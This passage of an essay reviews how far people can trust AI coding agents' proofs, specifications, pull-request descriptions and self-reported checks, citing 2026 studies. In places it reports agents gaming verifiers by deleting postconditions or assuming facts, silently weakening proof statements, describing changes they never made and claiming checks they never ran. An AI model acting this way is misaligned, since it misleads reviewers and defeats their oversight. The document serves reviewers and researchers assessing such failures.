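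The verifier can't run the loop on every possible list, so it reasons about a single pass using loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. It has to prove that the invariants hold at the start, when m is the first element, and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the postconditions follow from the invariants. The verifier also has to prove that the loop ends and that `a[k]` never reads past the end of the list.

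Dafny turns each of these obligations into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for values that would violate it. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the obligation is met. If it finds some or stops without an answer, Dafny reports an error, so a correct program can fail verification because an invariant is missing. People used to put a lot of work into finding invariants. Verus checks Rust programs in much the same way, and F* is another language built for writing programs and proofs together. All three require trusting a solver, which is a much larger program than Lean's kernel.

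Now suppose that the only postcondition is `ensures m >= 0`. A method that ignores the list and returns 0 passes. In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), the method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] and the verifier accepts it. The correct method would fail, because the largest element of [−5, −3] is negative. An agent that revises its code until Dafny accepts it would have to abandon the correct method.

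### How well agents write the proofs

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes Dafny code, reads the verifier's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. They tested it on DafnyBench, a set of 782 verified programs from which the invariants and other proof hints have been removed. The agent restored enough hints to verify 92.7% of the programs, compared with 68.5% for a single attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside the agent. Breen and colleagues also gave the agent 250 competition problems with specifications and had it write both the programs and the proofs. It succeeded on 56.4% of the problems overall and 28% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6% overall in a single attempt.

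An agent can also satisfy a verifier by cheating, for example by deleting a postcondition or telling Dafny to assume a fact without proof. The AxDafny system rejects any file that drops an original condition or assumes a fact this way. A second model checks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.

Breen and colleagues then translated the 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original competition tests. Only 38 passed. Of the rest, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. This is good evidence that a proof against a well-made specification rules out wrong answers. The proofs didn't cover speed because the specifications had no requirements for it, but the translation into Python also slowed the programs down.

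Proofs about realistic code are harder. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a prover on Anthropic's Fable 5 model that scores close to the maximum on older benchmarks. It proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements drawn from existing verification projects. The team then had agents write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated the solutions mechanically into Lean, and had a separate agent write statements about them for the prover to test. With 30 minutes for each statement, the prover succeeded on 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7%.

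The translated programs use machine integers, which, unlike mathematical integers, overflow when a number gets too large, so a proof has to show that this never happens. The prover succeeded on 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which spell out what a function requires and guarantees. It could neither prove nor refute the remaining statements, so some of them may be false.

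People who work on verification report that agents save them a lot of work. *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, describes three experts who spent two weeks directing agents in F*. They estimate that the same work would have taken about half a year by hand. If they mean half a year for one person, the agents cut the human effort to roughly a quarter. The experts described the problems in ordinary language, reviewed the specifications that the agents wrote and occasionally supplied an invariant.

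*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a larger saving on security software. Tobias Philipp wrote no code himself but supervised a coding agent, which produced 77,700 lines in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

These comparisons are with verification by hand, which took so much work that few people attempted it. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. A researcher who would otherwise read the code and run some tests needs to know whether a proof takes less work than that, which depends on how long it takes to check the specification. In Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (2026), a speaker who verified 121 variants of textbook algorithms with AI says that the bottleneck is now the time it takes to review the code and proofs. In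 principle, only the specifications need review, since the verifier checks the rest.

### What "verified" can leave out

Vempaty and colleagues argue that the word "verified" runs together three properties that need separate checks:

- the verifier accepts the program;
- the proof refers to the specification;
- the specification captures what the user wanted.

When a program's specification sits in its own file, the specification can be correct without the program being proved to satisfy it. The file may define "maximum" perfectly, but Dafny won't check a method against that definition unless the method has an `ensures` line that uses it. Vempaty and colleagues wrote a simple check for this, which they call the ensures-binding gate. It requires at least one postcondition to name something defined in the specification file, and it takes less than a hundredth of a second per component.

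They applied the gate to programs from a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code that is then compiled to Python. They reran this method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
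| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 1.9% for HumanEval may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method, included an example with no postcondition, only expected outputs, which Dafny checks when the program runs and does not try to prove. The model followed that example. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, not the method. The gate is also crude. It passes a definition that is always true but fails a postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` written directly in the method. That postcondition specifies exactly what a doubling function should do, but it fails because it names nothing in the specification file.

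The share of programs with no postcondition is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the gate. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had none. Dafny had shown that these programs terminate and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but had proved nothing general about their answers. The programs were mostly fine, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. But the evidence that their answers were right came from those tests, and the label "verified" added little to it.

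In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, seven agents divide the planning, specifying, programming and proving. The system marks a component as verified only if its proof passes the gate. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems. On MBPP-Rust, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 124 of these programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On part of VeriContest, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced one, and 229 of these programs (14.82%) failed hidden tests.

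Such failures could come from a specification that is too weak, a mistake in the translation to Rust, or a mistake in the tests. A program may also have been too slow, which was the most common cause of failure among Breen and colleagues' verified programs. These percentages therefore aren't error rates for specifications.

A more direct way to test a specification is to run it. Post2Exe, a check developed for VeriContest, turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For example, the maximum of [5, 3, 7] is 7, but the postcondition `m >= 0` also accepts 0, so it is too weak.

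Vempaty and colleagues took the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests, and ran Post2Exe and VeriContest's other checks on them. One of these checks compares the precondition with a reference. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. There is no breakdown of the failures, and some preconditions may have differed from the reference in ways that would rarely matter. Still, only about a third of the 1,545 fully verified programs passed both the hidden tests and these checks. Most of the others had passed every hidden test, so a user would probably have got working code, but with a certificate she couldn't rely on.

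### Mistakes in specifications

People make these mistakes too, even when building a benchmark. CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with a human-written reference specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited it with three AI agents and found that 80 of the 161 specifications were arguably wrong. They sent each finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted all of them.

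In 48 of the 80 problems, the fault was a mistake in writing Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification meant to require that if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element would instead require that the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element. No program can satisfy that when the list is empty.

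An agent that tries to prove a program correct against an impossible specification gets stuck and may notice why, but when the specification is too weak, the proof often succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 104 of the 161 problems, and 34 of those proofs used a flawed specification. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were 33 of 105 and 24 of 77. So about a third of the proofs that Lean accepted showed only that a program met a flawed specification.

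Comparing two specifications worked better. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. Where the proof failed, the agent had to explain the difference, which exposed most of the flaws. In 13 further problems, both versions were defensible because the description was ambiguous, often about edge-case inputs. Users would want to know about these ambiguities too, because only they can say which reading they meant.

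Sosso and colleagues also report that Claude wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the problems in at least one of its runs. The agent itself judged whether each specification was valid, meaning an acceptable reading of the description, though the researchers inspected the outputs for obvious errors. The problems were also very simple.

The same model did much worse on harder problems with a stricter test. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. They then compiled the specifications into runnable checks. Some of their test cases were inputs that Codeforces competitors had submitted to break each other's programs.

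One of their illustrations is a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns the leftmost position where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. They show four ways to get the specification wrong:

- the precondition forbids repeated numbers, which are allowed;
- the precondition permits unsorted lists;
- the postcondition doesn't allow −1;
- the postcondition accepts any position where the number occurs, even if it isn't the leftmost.

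If the precondition permits unsorted lists or the postcondition forbids −1, a correct program fails to verify, which at least prompts someone to investigate. But if the postcondition accepts any position, a wrong program can pass. A precondition that forbids repeated numbers is just as dangerous, because the proof then doesn't cover lists that contain them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 of computing per problem. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only the tests of valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 76.6%, so many of its specifications failed only because they were too permissive. Newer models would probably do better.

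GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve a problem that it couldn't specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single right output for each input and for which the model had written a wrong specification. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. Models have seen far more Python than Verus, which must explain part of the gap, but solving a problem still doesn't guarantee that an agent can specify it. Asking a model to review the specifications only partly helps. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own wrong specifications, it approved 49.

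### Reading the specification instead of the code

The optimistic view is that these problems are temporary. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher asked Claude Code to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in four days, while a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher looks forward to software for which users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. As in Miranda's argument about mathematics, people would read a short specification instead of a long program.

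A compiler is a favourable case. Its specification is roughly that the translated program does the same thing as the original. Stating this formally requires long definitions of both languages, but a project can reuse them across proofs, so the effort of checking them is shared. The researcher warns that models sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. Ganguly and colleagues prevent this by fixing the statement before the prover starts, and anyone who accepts proofs from an agent should probably do the same.

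In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) thinks the hard part is getting the specification right, because only the user knows what she meant. If she asks for a program that removes duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], she may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurs more than once. A proof can show that a program does either of these, but not which one she wanted.

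Lahiri also gives an example that shows the risk of checking a specification only by reading it. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Its two lines required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include every common element. An automated test found the gap by checking whether the specification rejected deliberately altered outputs.

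The experts had only two lines to read, and CLEVER's faulty specifications were for very simple problems, so I don't expect short specifications alone to make the remaining check reliable. A better approach, which Lahiri suggests, is to test the specification on examples and ask the user about the doubtful ones. His group's TiCoder system has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that make them produce different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

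The study was small, used benchmark problems and involved tests instead of proofs. But people can usually tell whether an output is right, even when they can't spot a missing condition in a formula. A researcher who receives a verified program could spend a few minutes running its specification on outputs she knows are right or wrong. This would have exposed both `m >= 0` and the empty list.

### Research code and research claims

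Some research code, including compilers and data structures, has a specification that experts can agree on. For example, inserting an item into a search tree should leave the tree in order, with its previous contents plus the new item. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes how agents produced more than 100,000 lines of F* for about 50 textbook data structures and algorithms in a few weeks, with none written by hand.

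Numerical kernels, the short routines that do most of the arithmetic in scientific computing, also have usable specifications. A fast matrix multiplication routine should give the same result as the slow textbook method, so the slow method can serve as the specification. But computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The specification must therefore include a limit on the acceptable difference, and working out that limit takes some numerical analysis.

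The benchmarks offer little evidence about code that uses floating-point numbers, the usual format for scientific data. Agarwal and colleagues left out problems with floating-point inputs or outputs, and Ganguly and colleagues included only a small subset of such problems. High success rates on problems with lists and integers may not carry over to floating-point code.

A claim such as "this experiment supports the hypothesis" has no usable specification. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method improves a model's accuracy, with a p-value of 0.01. The postcondition `p < 0.05` would not work, because a program that calculates p correctly can't guarantee that result before seeing the data, while a program that always returns 0.01 would pass. A postcondition could sensibly require p to equal the value computed from the data, but this would check only the arithmetic. The agent may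 still have tuned the new method more carefully than the old one, or run twenty versions of the experiment and reported the best. In paulgp's study of new listings, a proof that the code applied its formulas correctly would not have exposed the problem with the monthly data. Lahiri lists what a postcondition means for a machine-learning pipeline as an open problem.

Parts of an experiment can still have useful specifications. In machine learning, a common mistake is to test a model on examples that it saw during training. The condition that no training example appears in the test set takes one line:

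`ensures forall x :: x in train ==> x !in test`

A proof of this rules out exact copies for every dataset the program might receive, and a researcher can check the line at a glance. It doesn't rule out near-copies, such as the same photograph at a different size. It also doesn't show whether the test set resembles the cases the hypothesis is about, so somebody has to argue that in words.

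## Structured written arguments about code

An argument about code can follow a fixed form even when the claim has no formal specification. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) give an agent a template that it must complete before answering a question about a program. The agent states its premises, traces what the code does along each relevant path, and draws a conclusion from the traces. They call this semi-formal reasoning. The completed template is in English, so a proof checker cannot check it.

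### Two patches that look the same

Ugare and Chandra's main task is to compare two patches, which are sets of changes meant to fix the same bug. They count two patches as equivalent if every test in the project gives the same result with either one. Running the tests would show whether the patches are equivalent, but setting up each project to run its tests takes work, and they want feedback for training models that takes less work to produce. Their agent can read and search the project's files but can't run the project's code.

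One pair of patches comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Both are meant to fix how Django prints two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. Patch 1 passes the year to a function called `format`, asking for four digits, and keeps the last two characters. Patch 2 divides the year by 100 and prints the remainder as two digits.

Without the template, the agent tried the year 476. Python's built-in `format` function pads 476 to "0476", whose last two characters are "76". The remainder in patch 2 is also 76, so the agent concluded that the patches were equivalent.

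The template asks for more than a worked example:

- what each patch changes, and what the tests check;
- for each test, whether it passes with patch 1 and with patch 2, with a trace of the code that leads to each result;
- a test on which the patches differ, or a reason why there is none;
- a conclusion that follows from these entries.

To write the trace for patch 1, the agent looked up `format` and found that the same Django file defines its own function with that name. Python uses a file's own functions before its built-in ones, so patch 1 calls Django's version, which expects a date and crashes when it tries to read a day from the number 476. Patch 2 works, so the patches are not equivalent.

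The template makes an agent more likely to look at the code, but doesn't guarantee this. Ugare and Chandra overstate its effect when they write that an agent using it can't skip cases or make unsupported claims. The agent could still have written in the trace that `format` returns "0476". When Ugare and Chandra examined the remaining errors on a similar task, they found that the agent sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed from its name when the source code wasn't available.

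### How much the template helps

Ugare and Chandra tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three tasks: comparing patches, locating bugs in Java projects from a failing test, and answering questions about code. The bug-finding score is the share of bugs for which the agent's first five guesses covered every place the developers' fix changed.

| Task | Model | Sample | Without template | With template | Average steps |
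|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two agents' patches | Opus | 170 pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 → 28.2 |
| Compare an agent's patch with a correct one | Opus | 200 patches | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 → 37.8 |
| | Sonnet | 200 patches | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.7 → 43.2 |
| Locate a bug, less code to search | Opus | 43 bugs | 60.5% | 72.1% | – |
| Locate a bug, more code to search | Opus | 90 bugs | 43.3% | 47.8% | – |
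| | Sonnet | 90 bugs | 31.1% | 30.0% | – |
| Answer questions about code | Opus | 15 questions | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 → 19.7 |
| | Sonnet | 15 questions | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 → 25.3 |

The gains in comparing patches are substantial, though the agent needed about two to three times as many steps. The other results are weaker. Opus's gain on the 90 bugs was only four bugs, and Sonnet did slightly worse with the template. The question-answering test had only 15 questions, and two other language models graded the answers using rubrics written by experts.

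The reported percentages imply that 100 of the 170 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, the agent wrongly called 7 equivalent pairs different, down from 22, and wrongly called 12 non-equivalent pairs equivalent, down from 15. The second kind of error matters most to someone who uses the agent to approve patches, because it leads to false acceptances, and the template reduced it only slightly.

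The task with 200 patches is also easier than ordinary code review, because the agent could compare each patch with a known correct one. A researcher who has just asked for new code doesn't have one. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the template without a correct patch for comparison, on projects recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The agent read a patch and its tests and predicted whether the tests would pass. On 128 patches, the template slightly lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. On 200 harder ones, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.5% to 69.0%, and that of the other three models by a percentage point or less. He, Wang and colleagues ran the template only once per model and were comparing it with their own system, so small differences mean little. Still, the large gains did not appear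 in this setting.

### What a reader would still have to check

All these figures measure how often the agent is right, not how long a person takes to check its answer. Ugare and Chandra say they designed the completed templates to be easier to check by hand than a full record of the agent's actions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They scored only the final answers, because judging the reasoning step by step would have required experts. A correct answer supported by a bad argument could therefore have earned full marks.

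The template probably saves a reader more work when the agent says that two patches differ, because the agent then has to name a test that shows the difference. In the Django case, a reader can open one file, see the second `format` function and be convinced within minutes. If the agent says that two patches are equivalent, the reader has to check the traces for all the relevant tests and the agent's claim that it missed nothing, which may take nearly as long as a full check.

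Even a reader who confirms every step can be misled. One of the 15 questions asked whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a real case in which the directory could be missing, and answered that the check was necessary. The answer was wrong because another function, which the agent had not traced, already handled that case. The orderly traces would have given a reader no reason to look for that function.

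*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of whether organized evidence helps a reviewer, although its reviewers were language models. They had to accept or reject patches written by a coding agent. In one condition, they received a structured summary listing the changed code, the requirements it covered and possible omissions, none of it independently checked. With this summary, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in a set of 32 agent runs, but also 86% of the acceptable ones.

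So d − a, the difference that determined whether reports saved time in the invented examples, was only about 0.05. About a third of these runs were defective. If a human reader sorted patches this badly and a full check took 4 hours, reading a summary could save time only if it took less than about 8 minutes. The set was small and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the exact figure doesn't matter much. But a summary can make a reviewer more suspicious of everything without helping it tell good work from bad.

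When Guo and colleagues added the results of the projects' official tests, five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and two correctly classified all 122 patches in a fresh set. The same tests had defined which patches were correct, which makes these results less impressive. In practice, a reviewer would have to generate tests. With generated tests and automatic code analysis, the system rejected 76% of defective patches and 66% of acceptable ones, only a little better than before.

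### Turning the argument into logical facts

Another approach is to translate the agent's argument into a form that a program can check. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the agent's explanation into a list of simple facts, and a logic engine called Soufflé derives what follows from them. The paper's example is a five-line program in which the function `output` should receive only zeros. The program sets `a` to 0 and `d` to 2, passes `d` to `output`, copies `a` into `c`, and passes `c` to `output`.

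Each step becomes a fact, for example that d is not zero or that c is a copy of a. Under one rule, a copy of a zero is zero. Under another, the program is unsafe if `output` receives something that isn't zero. Soufflé derives that c is safe and d is not, so the program breaks the requirement.

An argument of this kind is right only if its facts are true of the code and its conclusion follows from those facts. Sistla and colleagues check only whether the conclusion follows, and leave checking the facts to future work. If d had been wrongly listed as zero, Soufflé would have found nothing wrong with the program. The method can therefore expose a gap in an argument, but a reader who wants to rely on the conclusion still has to compare the facts with the code.

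They first tried it on 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A testing tool had already shown that each bug was real, so the agent only had to explain the cause. It explained each bug five times, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The logical check confirmed 18 of these 88. The main obstacle was that the model often missed facts when extracting them from its own explanation. Extracting the facts five times and combining the lists raised the number confirmed to 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs. With a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the check confirmed 27 after a single extraction.

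None of the 12 invalid explanations passed the check, which is encouraging. But the check left 64 explanations undecided, 52 of them valid. A reader would have to go through all 64 by hand, with little indication from the check of which ones were wrong.

In the second experiment, the agent had to say whether the two code snippets in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 pairs, and the check caught 6 of these mistakes. In one of the caught mistakes, the agent had assumed from common naming habits that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were opposites. Soufflé treated them as unrelated because their names differed, so it rejected the equivalence.

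Because the check was so cautious, it confirmed only 3 of the 8 pairs that really were equivalent. It rejected one harmless change, from a `switch` statement to a chain of `if` statements, because the available facts couldn't express why the two versions matched. It never approved a pair that differed, but Sistla and colleagues had picked the pairs by hand, choosing 15 of the 20 so that their analysis could handle them. The results therefore demonstrate the method more than they estimate how it would perform on ordinary code.

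### Letting a program grade the evidence

He and colleagues' own system, AGINT, takes the grading of evidence away from the model. The model proposes entries for a template, and a harness, the ordinary program through which the agent uses its tools, decides by fixed rules whether to admit them. The harness gives each part of the template one of four grades:

- open: there is no entry yet;
- filled: the model has written something but cited no recognized source;
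- cited: the entry points to a file and line that exist;
- witnessed: the harness has run some code and observed the result itself.

The harness does not record an answer until the required parts reach the required grade. It also rejects answers that contradict the entries, such as a verdict that a patch is acceptable when a traced test fails. Anyone can rerun these checks on the finished template without a model. This would confirm that the agent followed the procedure, but not that its claims are true.

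Requiring a citation is a low standard, because the cited line may not support the claim. Guo and colleagues describe a patch that was supposed to make a Django search option accept only True and False. It tested whether the value was in `(True, False)`. An agent could accurately cite that line as evidence that the patch rejects everything else, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepts 1.

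AGINT improved the models' judgment when they couldn't run code, but mostly in weaker models. On the 128 patches, the accuracy of GLM-5, an open-weight model, rose from 54.7% to 63.0%, and it caught nearly three times as many bad patches. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose only from 69.5% to 70.8%. On the 200 harder patches, GLM-5 with AGINT was right 50.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, since half of the patches were good.

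The "witnessed" grade gives a reader much more to rely on. He and colleagues took 592 warnings that two automatic code analysers had raised in 30 Java projects. Each warning was about code that might either use a reference that points to nothing, which crashes the program, or open a resource such as a file and never close it. The agent had to write a small program that triggered the fault. The harness ran that program and accepted it only if the fault occurred at the exact line in the warning.

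AGINT, running on GLM-5, confirmed 355 of the 592 warnings (60%), at $3.66 per warning. An agent with the same model and an ordinary command line confirmed 311, at $8.83 per warning. He and colleagues also tested whether the harness would accept false evidence, using 142 pairs of small programs, one with a known fault and the other with the fault repaired. AGINT confirmed the fault in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the repaired ones, although the agent submitted supposed evidence for 138 of the repaired programs. However, they wrote two forgeries by hand that the crash test alone would have accepted, so the harness isn't secure against an agent that deliberately forges evidence.

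For a confirmed warning, a developer can run the small program and watch the fault happen. She doesn't have to read the agent's argument, but she does have to decide whether the fault matters, because the agent may have triggered it with an input that no real user would supply. The other 237 warnings stay unresolved unless someone reads the code, because failing to trigger a fault doesn't show that there is none. Similarly, a developer can reject a patch after one failing run but can't approve it on the basis of one successful run.

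## What coding agents tell reviewers about their changes and tests

Reviewers usually receive a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a title and a description. They rarely receive a completed template or a program that reproduces a crash. The reviewer sees the description alongside the diff, a list of every line added or removed. Most projects also run their automated tests on the new code. Someone then reads the request, asks for corrections, and either merges or closes it.

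The most common self-report from agents is the description of a code change. If it is accurate, reviewers can learn from it what the change is for and where to look before they open the diff. They can check it more easily than most self-reports because the code comes with it.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular public projects. They gave each request a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on three comparisons between the description and the code:

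- scope: does the length of the description suit the amount of code changed?
- file types: if it mentions tests or documentation, does the request change any such files?
- task type: does the wording fit the kind of task, such as a bug fix?

The score is 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type, and a pull request scoring below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch. Suppose a description promises new tests but the request changes no test file. If the request scores 0 for file types and 1 for the other two parts, its total is 0.6, so it counts as a high mismatch. If it instead scores 0 only for scope or only for task type, and 1 for the other two parts, its total is 0.7 and it doesn't count.

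To choose the threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. They spread this sample across agents, task types and score ranges. The threshold that best reproduced their labels flagged 406 of the 23,247 requests (1.7%). They then labelled another 374 high-mismatch requests. Of the 974 they labelled in total, 432 were partly aligned or misaligned, and they sorted these by type.

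In 45.4% of those 432, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or boilerplate text. paulgp's agent made the first of these mistakes when it logged a robustness check it hadn't run.

The 1.7% is probably too low, although the true share could be lower because some of the flagged descriptions were fine. The accuracy figures that Gong and colleagues report fit a sample in which the score flagged 31 of the 600 requests, 23 of them correctly, and missed 19 others that were misaligned. If the score had the same error rates across all 23,247 requests, about 550 of them (2.4%) would be misaligned. But flagged requests made up a larger share of the sample than of the full collection. If the unflagged requests in the full collection were misaligned as often as those in the sample (19 in 569), the total would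 be closer to 4.6%.

Even that estimate excludes partly aligned descriptions. The score also doesn't measure whether the code works. A description that says "fixes the crash on empty lists" can get full marks if the pull request changes a suitable amount of the right kind of code, even if the program still crashes. Reviewers therefore can't treat 1.7% as the share of descriptions that would mislead them.

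### Do bad descriptions cause rejection and delay?

Projects accepted 28.3% of the high-mismatch requests and 80.0% of the others. The accepted high-mismatch requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the other accepted requests. A request can wait for two days without anyone working on it, so this difference doesn't support Gong and colleagues' conclusion that a misleading description wastes around 40 hours per request. The high-mismatch requests also received fewer reviews and comments than the others.

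Much of the difference in acceptance rates comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot. It wrote 234 of the 406 high-mismatch requests, and projects accepted 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of high-mismatch requests and 82% of the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

Many of Copilot's pull requests may have been unfinished. In 74% of its mismatches, the description claimed changes that were never made, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who closes an empty pull request because the work is missing would have closed it even with an accurate description. Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the task type and the size of the change, and the association between mismatched descriptions and rejection remained. But they didn't measure whether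 the work was finished or correct, and unfinished or incorrect work could explain both the bad description and the rejection.

The evidence on delay is weaker still because projects merged only 115 of the high-mismatch requests. The 112 included in the breakdown by agent took an average of about 34 hours to merge, so a few very slow requests seem to have raised the overall figure. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent whose high-mismatch requests took significantly longer. Copilot's were merged faster than its other requests, but there were only eight.

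A mismatch between a pull request's description and its changes can still be a useful warning. Checking for an empty diff takes seconds, and a program can check whether a pull request described as adding tests changes any test files. But a description can pass both checks and be wrong about what the code does.

### How much to trust "all checks passed"

Agents often support a claim about how code behaves by saying they tested it. How much a reviewer should infer from this depends on how often wrong code passes the agent's own checks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten models working as terminal agents, which carry out tasks by entering commands on a command line. Each model attempted each of the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times.

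Language models read the record of each attempt, identified when the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of the agent's first round of checks on it. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that first complete solution on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

| Measure | Exact meaning | Average |
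|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Share of complete first solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.53% |
| Verification outcome rate | Share of attempted checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% |
| Error detection rate | Share of wrong solutions for which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% |
| Error-signal precision | Share of solutions with an exposed error that were in fact wrong | 92.65% |
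| Correct pass rate | Share of right solutions for which the checks found no error | 90.25% |
| Verification pass reliability | Share of solutions with no exposed error that were in fact right | 51.52% |
| Repair success rate | Share of wrong solutions with an exposed error that the agent went on to put right | 49.36% |

The agents almost always checked their work, and the errors their checks found were usually real. But when the checks found no errors, the solution was right only about half the time. One reason is that a check can cover very little. If an agent merely confirms that a requested file exists, the study counts this as a clean result.

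The models got 31.93% of their first solutions right, so at these average rates, 1,000 first solutions would include 319 right ones and 681 wrong ones. Of the right ones, 288 (90.25%) pass the agent's checks. The checks expose errors in 61.43% of the wrong ones, so the other 263 also pass, ignoring the few checks that gave no usable result. Of the 551 solutions that pass, 288 are right, so someone who hears "all checks passed" should raise her confidence that a solution is right from 32% to about 52%. The table gives 51.52% instead, mainly because Luo and colleagues calculated each measure separately for every model before averaging.

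The same calculation works for other starting points. The odds that a solution is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A clean result multiplies these odds by

(share of right solutions that pass) / (share of wrong solutions that pass) = 0.9025 / 0.3857 ≈ 2.3.

A clean result should raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 70%, or from 80% to about 90%. At 90%, one solution in ten would still be wrong. An exposed error is much stronger evidence, because it divides the odds that the solution is correct by about 6. That would lower her confidence from 50% to 14%.

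This also explains why a clean result was right 67.32% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 29.75% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The small model's checks caught more of its errors (69.75% compared with 57.79%), though those errors may also have been cruder and easier to catch. Its clean results were still less reliable because only 12% of its first solutions were right, compared with 49% for Opus. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often an agent succeeds at similar tasks to interpret its clean results. Newer models that succeed more often should have more reliable clean results even if their checks are no better.

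Some of these figures depend on how accurately language models classified the checks. On 20 attempts that people had also reviewed, each of the three models got the full classification right 77% to 87% of the time. Luo and colleagues reduced such errors by taking the models' majority vote.

The 51.52% applies to the first complete solution, and agents usually keep working after that. They fixed about half of the errors that their checks exposed, and the share of correct solutions rose from 31.93% to 57.34% by the end. Checking is useful to the agent, but less so to a reviewer who sees only the final version, because the agent has already fixed many of the errors its checks could find. If nearly every result comes with a statement that the checks passed, the reviewer can't use that statement to choose which results to examine.

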